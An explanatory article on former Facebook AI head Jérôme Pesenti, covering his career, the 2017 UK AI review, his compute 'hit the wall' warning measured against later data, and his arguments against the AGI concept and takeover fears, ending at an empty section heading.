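# Jérôme Pesenti's views on AGI, AI risk and the limits of deep learning

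## Who is Jérôme Pesenti, and what shaped his view of AI?

Jérôme Pesenti is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who ran artificial intelligence (AI) at Facebook, now Meta, from January 2018 to June 2022. In that post he became known for playing down his own field, arguing that "artificial general intelligence" is a misleading term, that human-level AI was a long way off, and that research could not keep relying on ever more computing power for progress. "We are very, very far from human intelligence," he told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*. He said AI at the time was "more on the level of pattern matching than robust semantic understanding".

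He was talking about deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Engineers build a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, and train it on large amounts of data. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called parameters, and requires compute, meaning both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it. Scaling means making models better by using more compute, data and parameters. The best-known products of scaling are large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. One example is GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020.

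Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, though definitions vary and Pesenti objects to the term. He accepted human-level intelligence, AI that matches people, as a research goal, but distinguished it from AGI. Some writers expect an AI that can improve itself to keep doing so and surpass human intelligence, which they call the singularity. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Pesenti cared more about present harms, the damage AI systems already do through bias, toxic output or a lack of robustness (a tendency to fail on unfamiliar input). Work on fairness, robustness and transparency is called responsible AI, and the Facebook team that did this work was named Responsible AI.

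### Vivisimo, Watson and the trouble with hype

Pesenti came to these views as a product builder. From 1998 to 2000 he did machine-learning research in Carnegie Mellon University's computer science department, and in 2000 he and his fellow researchers turned that work into Vivisimo, a company that sold software for searching and analysing text. Vivisimo grew to 130 employees, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's conference biography, *Jerome Pesenti*, and its customers included Procter & Gamble, Airbus and the US Air Force. IBM then bought the company, and Pesenti joined IBM.

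At IBM, Pesenti worked on Watson. The original Watson was a question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM later used the name as a brand for its business AI. Becker's Hospital Review lists his titles as chief scientist for big data, vice president of Watson Core Technology and vice president of Watson Platform. News reports later called him a scientist who "helped build" Watson, which is true of the version IBM sold to other firms. His team developed software for answering questions, holding dialogues, recognising speech and translating, and he led the creation of Watson's cloud services, according to the education podcaster Sarlin in *Sizzle AI and the Rise of the AI Study Companion*.

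Watson also had a reputation for hype. In September 2016, by then at the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, Pesenti asked the audience at a symposium on AI in bioscience for some healthy scepticism. The technology, he said, was probably "two steps behind PR". The Register's *Robot overlords?* (2016) reports his argument that overselling leads to bogus demonstrations and unrealistic expectations. People start out believing that AI can do everything, he said, "but nothing can do everything", and he included Watson in this. He was giving a general warning rather than an insider's account of what had gone wrong at IBM, though he had spent years on the selling side. At Facebook he was still giving the same advice ("don't overhype it") to *Wired*.

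IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, disagreed about Watson. "We never overpromised," she told *Fortune* (2019), though she acknowledged that the idea had mesmerised the world. *Fortune*'s writer thought that "pretty much the entire world" believed IBM had overhyped the technology.

Accounts of Pesenti's rank at BenevolentAI differ. The Register called him head of technology in 2016. In October 2017 his official title was chief executive of BenevolentTech, the company's technology division, but that same month the investor and interviewer Turck, in his *"In Conversation" Series*, called him chief executive of BenevolentAI itself. In August 2023 Pesenti told the start-up news site FinSMEs that he had been "co-CEO" of BenevolentAI. Most likely, he ran the technology half of the business and shared the top job, and journalists shortened this in different ways.

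### The 2017 review for the UK government

While at BenevolentAI, Pesenti also did his one large piece of public policy work, an independent review of the AI industry that the UK government announced in March 2017 as part of its Digital Strategy. He led it with Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton. Ministers asked them how AI could "best thrive and grow in the UK", and they published *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* on 15 October 2017. The UK government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), put the potential gain to the economy at £630 billion.

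The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) sets out all 18 of the review's recommendations: three on data, six on skills, three on research and six on getting organisations to use AI. The first concerns data trusts, which are agreed frameworks under which an organisation that holds data can share it, securely and to the benefit of both sides, with one that wants to develop AI. Another would have made the right to read published research include, by default, the right to mine it for data, so long as the resulting products did not substitute for the original works.

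On skills, Hall and Pesenti wanted industry to pay for a master's programme with a first intake of 300 students. They wanted government and universities to create at least 200 more PhD places, with the number growing every year. They also proposed one-year conversion degrees for graduates in other subjects, and international fellowships named after Alan Turing. They wanted the Alan Turing Institute, then limited to five universities, to become the national institute for AI and data science.

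Two of the less prominent recommendations are relevant to what Pesenti said later. One was that the Turing Institute and three public research bodies should coordinate demand for computing capacity and negotiate for it on behalf of British researchers. So in 2017 he was already treating compute as a scarce resource that someone had to negotiate for, some time before he warned that its rising cost would stop the field's progress. The other was that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, should work with the Turing Institute on a framework for explaining decisions that AI makes or helps to make. This is the closest the 18 recommendations come to discussing risk, and none of them covers AGI, machines that might escape human control, or catastrophe.

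This gap reveals little, because the government had commissioned a plan for growing an industry. But the two leaders emphasized different things on the day of publication. Hall spoke of the need for scientists, businesses and government to address how AI would affect society. Pesenti called the proposals "practicable and deliverable" and summed them up as data, skills and uptake. Nearly everything he said about AI afterwards shows the same preference for problems that people can start work on now.

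The UK government adopted a good part of the plan. On 26 April 2018 it published the *AI Sector Deal* (2018), an agreement with the AI industry which it said "responds to the recommendations of the AI Review". The package came to nearly £1 billion, according to the government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). It set up the AI Council that the review had asked for, with the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub as chair and Hall as its champion for skills. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, became an adviser to the government's new Office for AI.

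Data trusts started more slowly. The government and the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, ran three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich, and published the findings in April 2019. The UK government reported "huge demand" for data trusts. But the research concentrated on scoping and co-design, the first stages in the life of a trust, so it provided little evidence of how well one works in operation.

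In 2018 the UK government quoted Hall as delighted to see the recommendations "turned into reality", and five years later Pesenti told FinSMEs that the government had implemented most of them. Both were judging their own work. The money and the AI Council support their assessments rather more than the data trust pilots do. The Sector Deal is no longer current policy. The UK government withdrew the deal's one-year progress report on 23 June 2025 and now marks the deal as withdrawn too.

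### What he ran at Facebook

Three months after the review came out, Facebook hired him as vice president of AI. The job was new, Aiello reported for CNBC, and put him in charge of two groups. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's fundamental research lab, had more than 130 people around the world. Applied Machine Learning turned research into working systems for Facebook's products.

The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, joined Facebook in late 2013 as the founding director of FAIR, according to the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun*. When Pesenti arrived, LeCun became chief AI scientist. SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018) called Pesenti "his replacement". But LeCun said that Pesenti was not replacing him as director of FAIR and that the management changes there had taken place months before, according to Analytics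 India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?*. LeCun explained that Facebook had needed one person to "oversee all the AI at Facebook" and connect it with the products.

In City A.M.'s *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI*, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer said Pesenti would manage both groups from day to day and "drive our AI strategy across the entire company". This left LeCun free to concentrate on research, whose direction he largely set. Pesenti therefore spoke about the limits of deep learning as the executive responsible for a leading laboratory, with a close view of its results and costs.

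His daily work was closer to Facebook's products. The company was under heavy criticism over fake news and online extremism, and it hoped AI would help with both. In *Facebook as an AI company*, Pesenti told Turck that by June 2020 thousands of its engineers and researchers spent most of their time on machine learning. One job of his own group, which he called the core AI team, was to work with product groups on large advances, for example in content moderation. He told Turck there was "pretty much a deep learning system in every single Facebook product". Someone in that job sees AI fail at small, specific tasks every week, which may explain some of his impatience with talk of machines taking over. Facebook was no keener on such talk. In *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, the *Fortune* journalist Kahn (2020) answered the headline's question with "Not so much".

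Pesenti lists four achievements of Meta's AI group during his time there: PyTorch, AI for content moderation, very large models for advertising and recommendations, and FAIR's research. PyTorch is free software for building and training neural networks. Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, says in its introduction to an interview with him that he led the team that developed PyTorch. But the first public version came out in early 2017, a year before he joined.

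### From Meta to a learning app

He left as part of a reorganisation he had planned himself. Meta's central AI group served the whole company, and Pesenti had concluded that this gave it leverage in some areas but made it hard to integrate AI deeply into the products. On 2 June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, announced in a post for Meta (2022) that the product groups would take over their own AI systems. The teams working on recommendations, advertising and user protection moved to product engineering. Responsible AI joined a team called Social Impact, and FAIR moved to the research arm of Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, with its mission unchanged. Pesenti stayed until the middle of the month to help with the change. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* reported that LeCun kept his post as chief AI scientist.

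Pesenti's reasons for going into education amount to a criticism of his previous work. He told Fore and Suarez (2023), in *Meta's top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech*, that his team's systems had been "very impactful, especially for the bottom line of the company", but he thought "the jury's still out" on whether they made people's lives better. He was blunter with Sarlin, saying that Meta had been very good at keeping people "hooked" and that he wanted to use the same techniques for something clearly valuable to them.

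The result was Sizzle AI, a New York company with $7.5 million in seed funding. It launched a free app in August 2023. Students type in or photograph a problem, and the app takes them through it step by step. By late October it had more than 75,000 weekly users. Pesenti has since focused more on test preparation. A student uploads a teacher's study guide, and the app breaks it into skills and generates short exercises for each.

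Sizzle depends on the technology whose limits Pesenti had stressed at Facebook. It runs on several AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and Pesenti says large language models have made it much easier to produce an almost endless supply of learning material. He hires only developers who know how to use such models, but he still describes them as tools. He thinks AI will never replace a teacher, and he compares it to a pocket calculator, which can make people more efficient or make them lazy. An undated ASU+GSV Summit biography lists him as the company's head.

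## Did Pesenti's warning that deep learning would "hit the wall" come true?

Pesenti's warning came partly true. He was right that the compute behind the largest AI systems could not keep growing tenfold a year, and that efficiency would become a main source of progress. But he was wrong that nobody could afford an experiment costing hundreds of millions of dollars, as OpenAI paid for one within about three years.

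### What he said, July 2019 to June 2020

He first gave the warning at a conference in July 2019. According to VentureBeat (2019), he told the audience that the field's growing need for compute was "keeping me up at night". He said Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment. He expected their use of compute to keep growing, but more slowly, because "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". He wanted better software and better-optimised hardware instead. As an example of a cheaper approach, VentureBeat cited Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon that could take on world-class poker players and had cost $150 in cloud computing to train.

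Pesenti gave the warning in a December 2019 interview with Will Knight for *Wired*. He said the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year. An experiment might cost seven figures at the time, he said, but the cost could not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford it. He therefore expected the field to hit the wall "at some point", and added that "in many ways we already have".

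*Wired*'s headline added the word "soon", and others repeated it, for example Changelog in *Facebook's AI chief says the field will soon ‘hit the wall’*. Mic's later article, *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, described a slowdown already under way. Pesenti had given no date, but he had said of hitting the wall that "we already have", so "soon" was not very unfair to him.

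*Facebook’s AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall*, an early rebuttal in Analytics India Magazine, gave his ceiling on the cost of an experiment as eight or nine figures, a tenth of the one he gave Knight. Its writer argued that researchers always find a way round such obstacles, and put some hope in quantum computing, new AI processors and open-source software.

By June 2020 Pesenti was playing the remark down. "I was just stating the obvious", he told Turck, because tenfold growth could not last forever and any exponential trend must stop before it uses up all the atoms in the universe. In the same answer he said that "scale works". Larger systems kept performing better, which surprised him and many other experts. His own team had just built BlenderBot, a chatbot with 9 billion parameters, a size he said would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. He was working on more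 efficient models and specialised hardware while still pushing his researchers to find the next advance from scaling up.

Pesenti was warning about a rate of growth and its cost. He had other doubts about deep learning, including how far it was from human intelligence, but he did not claim that bigger models had stopped getting better.

### Could compute keep growing tenfold a year?

Pesenti took the tenfold figure from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, where OpenAI estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training each of several well-known systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The number rose 300,000-fold. OpenAI first gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, and later changed it to 3.4. Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies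 compute by about 10.8 in a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten. Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years.

Pesenti applied the same growth rate to costs. The table starts with an experiment costing $1 million in 2019, the bottom of his "seven figures". The last column shows the experiment's cost rising 3.5-fold a year, which is how fast training costs have actually risen according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

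| Year | Cost at tenfold a year | Cost at 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2021 | $100 million | $12 million |
| 2022 | $1 billion | $43 million |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $150 million |
| 2025 | $1 trillion | $1.8 billion |
| 2026 | $10 trillion | $6.4 billion |

OpenAI estimated that the world spends $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. If the cost of the largest experiments had kept growing tenfold each year, a single experiment would have cost that much by 2025, so Pesenti was right that this growth could not continue.

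OpenAI agreed that cost would eventually limit growth. When that would happen was harder to say, and OpenAI read its own numbers differently from Pesenti. It reasoned that companies were using most of their neural-network compute for inference (running models they had already trained), so they could afford far larger fleets of chips for training if they had a reason to. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to feel sure it would not. Pesenti told Turck that inference was still Facebook's largest machine-learning cost, but he did not draw the same conclusion from it.

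Growth in training compute did slow. In OpenAI's earlier series, compute doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That adds up to roughly a 10,000-fold increase, compared with about 500,000-fold if it had grown tenfold a year. The two series are not quite comparable, since OpenAI's also covered games, vision and translation. But they support what Pesenti said in July 2019, that companies would use more compute every year and the increases would get smaller, though the slowdown has been too mild to call a wall.

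Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training and better processors. Analytics India Magazine's writer was right about the processors, but Epoch AI does not list quantum computing as a cause.

### Did progress come from efficiency?

Pesenti's forecast has held up best on efficiency. He told Turck that much of the field, including his own team, had focused on making models more accurate and now had to balance that against efficiency.

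Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. Then they assumed that ability follows the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is ability, *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how strongly ability responds to compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k* they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family share a training recipe, so differences in ability should come from differences in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6. A developer could therefore match last year's model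 with about a sixth of last year's compute.

The same figures suggest that better algorithms and more compute contributed roughly equally to progress at the frontier. Ability there rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units, and fivefold growth in compute would have added 0.27 (0.168 times the natural logarithm of 5).

The sixfold figure is uncertain, though, because *k* differs so much between the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to 50-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16-fold to 60-fold a year by following the models that reached a given level with the least compute and by counting improvements made after the main training run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public methods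 and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

The figure may be low partly because Patel and Han worked at small scale. Many of the best ideas in deep learning save little compute in a small model but a great deal in a large one. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating from those results makes it 91 times as efficient at the scale researchers used when they introduced it in 2017.

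This complicates Pesenti's advice. He presented efficiency as what the field would need once it could no longer buy so much more compute. But if the best efficiency gains appear only in large models, a laboratory needs a lot of compute to benefit from them. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while that of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek used less chip time because it had better algorithms, and the most effective of them work best at scale.

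The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

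Overall progress hasn't slowed either, though some coverage in 2019 suggested it would. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model ability rose by 6 points a year among older, non-reasoning models. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress has sped up even in pretraining, the stage that depends most directly on scale. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains in measured ability have not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

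### Who could afford it?

Knight also reported the clearest example of a training cost above the limit Pesenti had described to him. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. Altman said it had cost more. A year later, Pesenti's former employer, Meta, came close to nine figures with Llama 3.1, whose final training run would have cost $62 million to $93 million at an assumed rent of $2 to $3 an hour for each chip.

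It is less clear whether anyone has spent $1 billion or more on a single run, because companies do not publish the cost of their latest models. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $100 million in 2023, the largest runs of 2026 would cost about $4 billion. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that its own models cost much less. Meta put the Llama run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ on the same chips would cost roughly $160 million to $240 million, and less on newer chips. On that estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models cost less than $1 billion each, not counting trial runs before the final one. Some of the best models in the world may therefore have stayed within Pesenti's upper limit of $1 billion, thanks to the efficiency he called for.

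Companies' total spending on compute has reached a scale that he plainly did not expect. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including what it used to serve customers, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and still could not buy enough compute to meet demand. The price of computing fell, but use grew faster, so total spending rose.

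Pesenti's mistake probably stemmed from Facebook's business model. "We're not selling AI, we're not a vendor", he told Turck. Facebook treated a training run as a research expense that might someday improve its advertising or moderation, and by that standard $100 million was absurd. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a better model brings in revenue directly, and an investor can treat the cost of a training run much like the cost of building a factory.

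Investors had to take some of this on trust. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to put $50 billion into American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, much of it raised before the company's revenue took off. The bet has paid off so far. OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Anthropic's reached $65 billion in July, according to *Financial Times* figures that the software developer Simon Willison collected in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026). That is well above the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute by the third quarter.

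A shortage of money could still slow the field down. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that in June 2026 five of the biggest builders of data centres, including Meta, were on course to be spending more on capital projects by the third quarter than their operations brought in. It puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. The supply of chips is another constraint. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, while Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. The two companies can sustain that growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that, together with Elon Musk's xAI, they had only about 20% to 30% of the total at the end of 2025. Once that share stops growing, their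 compute can grow no faster than the supply of chips.

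## Why does Pesenti reject AGI and fears of an AI takeover?

Pesenti rejects AGI because he thinks no intelligence is general, not even ours, and because people use the term to suggest a machine that improves itself without end. This objection is largely to the term itself. He plays down an AI takeover because he considers it too remote to justify diverting attention from present harms. That argument depends on a forecast that looks much shakier in December 2026 than when he made it.

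Pesenti disliked the concept of AGI, but he supported the goal of matching human intelligence. When Knight asked in December 2019 whether Facebook was trying to build AGI, as DeepMind and OpenAI were, Pesenti answered that his lab aimed to match human intelligence. The lab was still very far from that, he said, "but we think it's a great objective". He said many people in the lab, including LeCun, did not find the concept of AGI interesting or meaningful. A month later, he told Kahn more bluntly, "I don't believe in AGI." LeCun had used the term himself in 2017, when he said that researchers were "still quite far from building artificial general intelligence", as Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*.

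### The exchange with Elon Musk

Pesenti's view reached a much wider audience through an argument on Twitter. On 12 May 2020, CNBC published a story about how AI researchers saw Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI. According to Rogers, several unnamed researchers called his comments on AI "inappropriate" and urged the public not to take them too seriously. One AI executive complained that Musk veered between voicing worries about AI and hyping AGI, which gave the public an unrealistic idea of how mature AI was. The executive asked for anonymity because the company might work for one of Musk's businesses (Smith, 2020, *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*).

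Pesenti replied to the story the next morning under his own name. He thought many people in the field would be happy to criticise Musk publicly, and wrote that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about" on this subject. He also wrote that there was "no such thing as AGI" and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence", and added the hashtag "#noAGI". In a follow-up that day, which The Next Web reproduced, he called AGI "a meaningless concept". He agreed that AI carried many risks but said that Musk distracted people from real issues such as fairness by talking about the wrong risks, "machines taking over".

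Musk replied on Thursday, "Facebook sucks". LeCun retorted that Tesla's engineers still needed PyTorch, Facebook's software, to build their products, and the argument went no further.

Pesenti said he was giving a "personal opinion", and Facebook declined to comment. But his colleagues had been saying similar things for years. In July 2017 Musk called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in a live broadcast that he was optimistic about AI, according to Fortune (2017). Zuckerberg also called Musk "irresponsible", and LeCun called him "nuts" the following year, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's head of AI says Elon Musk 'has no idea'* (2020).

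The complaint that Musk was erratic had some merit. Before the exchange he had put the chance of making AI safe at 5% to 10%. By February 2025 he thought a good outcome was about 80% likely, according to the campaign group ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*. He may have changed his mind, but neither number seems carefully calculated. This counts against Musk as a forecaster but has little bearing on whether AI could become dangerous.

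### Is human intelligence general?

Pesenti gave his reasons most fully to Turck a month after the tweet. He said human intelligence is biased, specific to our world and fitted to our survival on this planet. He granted that it is more general than computer intelligence, but said there was no such thing as *a* general intelligence. He called his campaign against the term "a bit of a crusade".

LeCun made a more technical version of the same argument in a December 2025 dispute with Hassabis. He conceded that a human brain can in theory carry out any computation, but said it is hopelessly inefficient at most of them. He also said a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions, or rules that give an output for each input, as Webull reported.

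Rough arithmetic shows why LeCun is right about this. A system with 60 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible inputs. A function assigns an answer to each of them, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible functions. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each stores ten bits. It can then be in at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so it could learn almost none of those functions. An eye has vastly more than 60 inputs.

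But the same arithmetic applies to every computer anyone could build. Nearly all of those functions are also random tables of answers that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. By "general" he meant able to learn a very wide range of things, and human brains are extremely general in that sense. A person can learn chess, Portuguese and plumbing. An AI that could learn as wide a range of things would matter a great deal, whatever people called it.

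Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to define breadth precisely. Their "Levels of AGI", which ESSEC Metalab reproduces, rate performance separately from generality. A "virtuoso" system performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. At the time, the researchers listed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. They listed no general system at the expert level or above. The levels address part of Pesenti's complaint to Turck that people "throw a lot in that term", because they define AGI without including a singularity.

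Pesenti told Kahn that he would rather set goals for how software learns, such as applying a skill from one task to a new one or needing less data. Software that gets better at both is becoming more general in Hassabis's sense. Pesenti had a fair point about a vague word, and "human-level" is arguably clearer. But "there is no such thing as AGI" sounds like a claim about what engineers can build, and his argument doesn't support that claim.

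### Would an AI keep improving itself?

Pesenti also objected that people associate the term "AGI" with the singularity. He told Knight that they assume an AGI could keep improving itself, but "there's no real model for that". His only evidence was that humans can't make themselves more intelligent. He told Turck, more narrowly, that reaching human level would not in itself bring about a singularity.

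The narrower claim is sound, but the comparison with humans is weak. Nobody can rewrite their own brain or run a thousand copies of it, but engineers rewrite and copy AI programs all the time, and a program that could do an engineer's job could do this too.

A simple model is also easy to write down. Let *A* be the quality of AI systems, and suppose that better systems speed up AI research:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ʳ

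Here *c* is a constant and *r* measures how much each improvement helps with the next. If *r* is below 1, *A* keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the percentage rises every year, and the equation makes *A* infinite within a finite time. No real system could do this, because chips, electricity and experiments all limit growth. But *r* could stay above 1 for long enough to change a great deal. Pesenti's argument would have been stronger if he had said that nobody knew the value of *r*.

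Nobody knows it now either, and the evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

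Part of the difference may be one of definition, since Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps to build its successors, which is a looser idea than a machine improving itself alone. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining doesn't settle the matter, because researchers disagree about its cause. The feedback that Pesenti saw no model for has therefore begun, but people still do much of the work and it has not produced anything like a singularity.

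### Do people use the term to pursue an agenda?

Pesenti told Knight he thought people were throwing around the idea of endless self-improvement "to pursue a certain agenda". He didn't say whose agenda or what it was. Knight had just named DeepMind and OpenAI, so Pesenti may have had them in mind.

Many people share the suspicion. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming’*, reported that by March 2025 Altman was saying AGI was "coming into view", and that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, reported that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called the fascination with AI outsmarting humans "very religious".

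But Mensch competes with OpenAI, and Pesenti worked for a company that competed with OpenAI and DeepMind for researchers and had its own reasons to want the public to stay calm about AI. If motives discredit the warnings, they also discredit the dismissals. Some warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, has become one of the best-known academics to warn of extreme risks. The suspicion justifies checking a company's claims about its own products, but not much more.

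### How far off is human-level AI?

In June 2020 Pesenti said that nobody had a good idea of when AI would match human intelligence, but that it would not happen in the next decade. In the published transcript, he then says both that it will happen in "two or three decades" and that it will take "much longer". One of these is probably a transcription error, so his only clear prediction is that it would not happen before June 2030.

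His evidence was what AI couldn't do at the time. He told Turck that BlenderBot could keep up a conversation for half an hour without boring anyone, but had little common sense or memory and could not fully reason. He said Facebook's researchers thought of the field as "one percent done". But he disagreed when an audience member cited the Berkeley professor Michael Jordan's view that such systems don't deserve the name AI. Pesenti said people stop saying a problem requires intelligence once a computer has solved it, and he pointed out that AI had mastered the game of Go much sooner than expected.

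In the same interview he cited mathematics as an example of the technology's promise. His team had used a transformer to solve integrals and differential equations, and it did as well as long conventional algorithms, or better. AI has since gone much further in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

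These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field was one percent done six years earlier, but they don't show that AI has matched people at everything. Because a computer can check a proof, a model can train on millions of problems and learn from each result. That is much harder in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

Leaders of the top AI labs now expect human-level AI within Pesenti's ten years. Hassabis had earlier given AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving within five years, according to Webull. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In 2022,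 Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Fortune (2022) responded with an essay accusing Musk of misleading the public.

Such forecasts are the kind Pesenti distrusted, and the people making them have a stake in them. They also define AGI differently. Hassabis sets a high bar and has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Legg's "minimal" AGI is a lower bar. Pesenti never gave a test for matching human intelligence, so in 2030 he and his critics could look at the same systems and still disagree about whether he was right. He could still be right under a strict definition, but the next decade is plainly less certain now than he made it sound in 2020.

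### How far does he dismiss a takeover?

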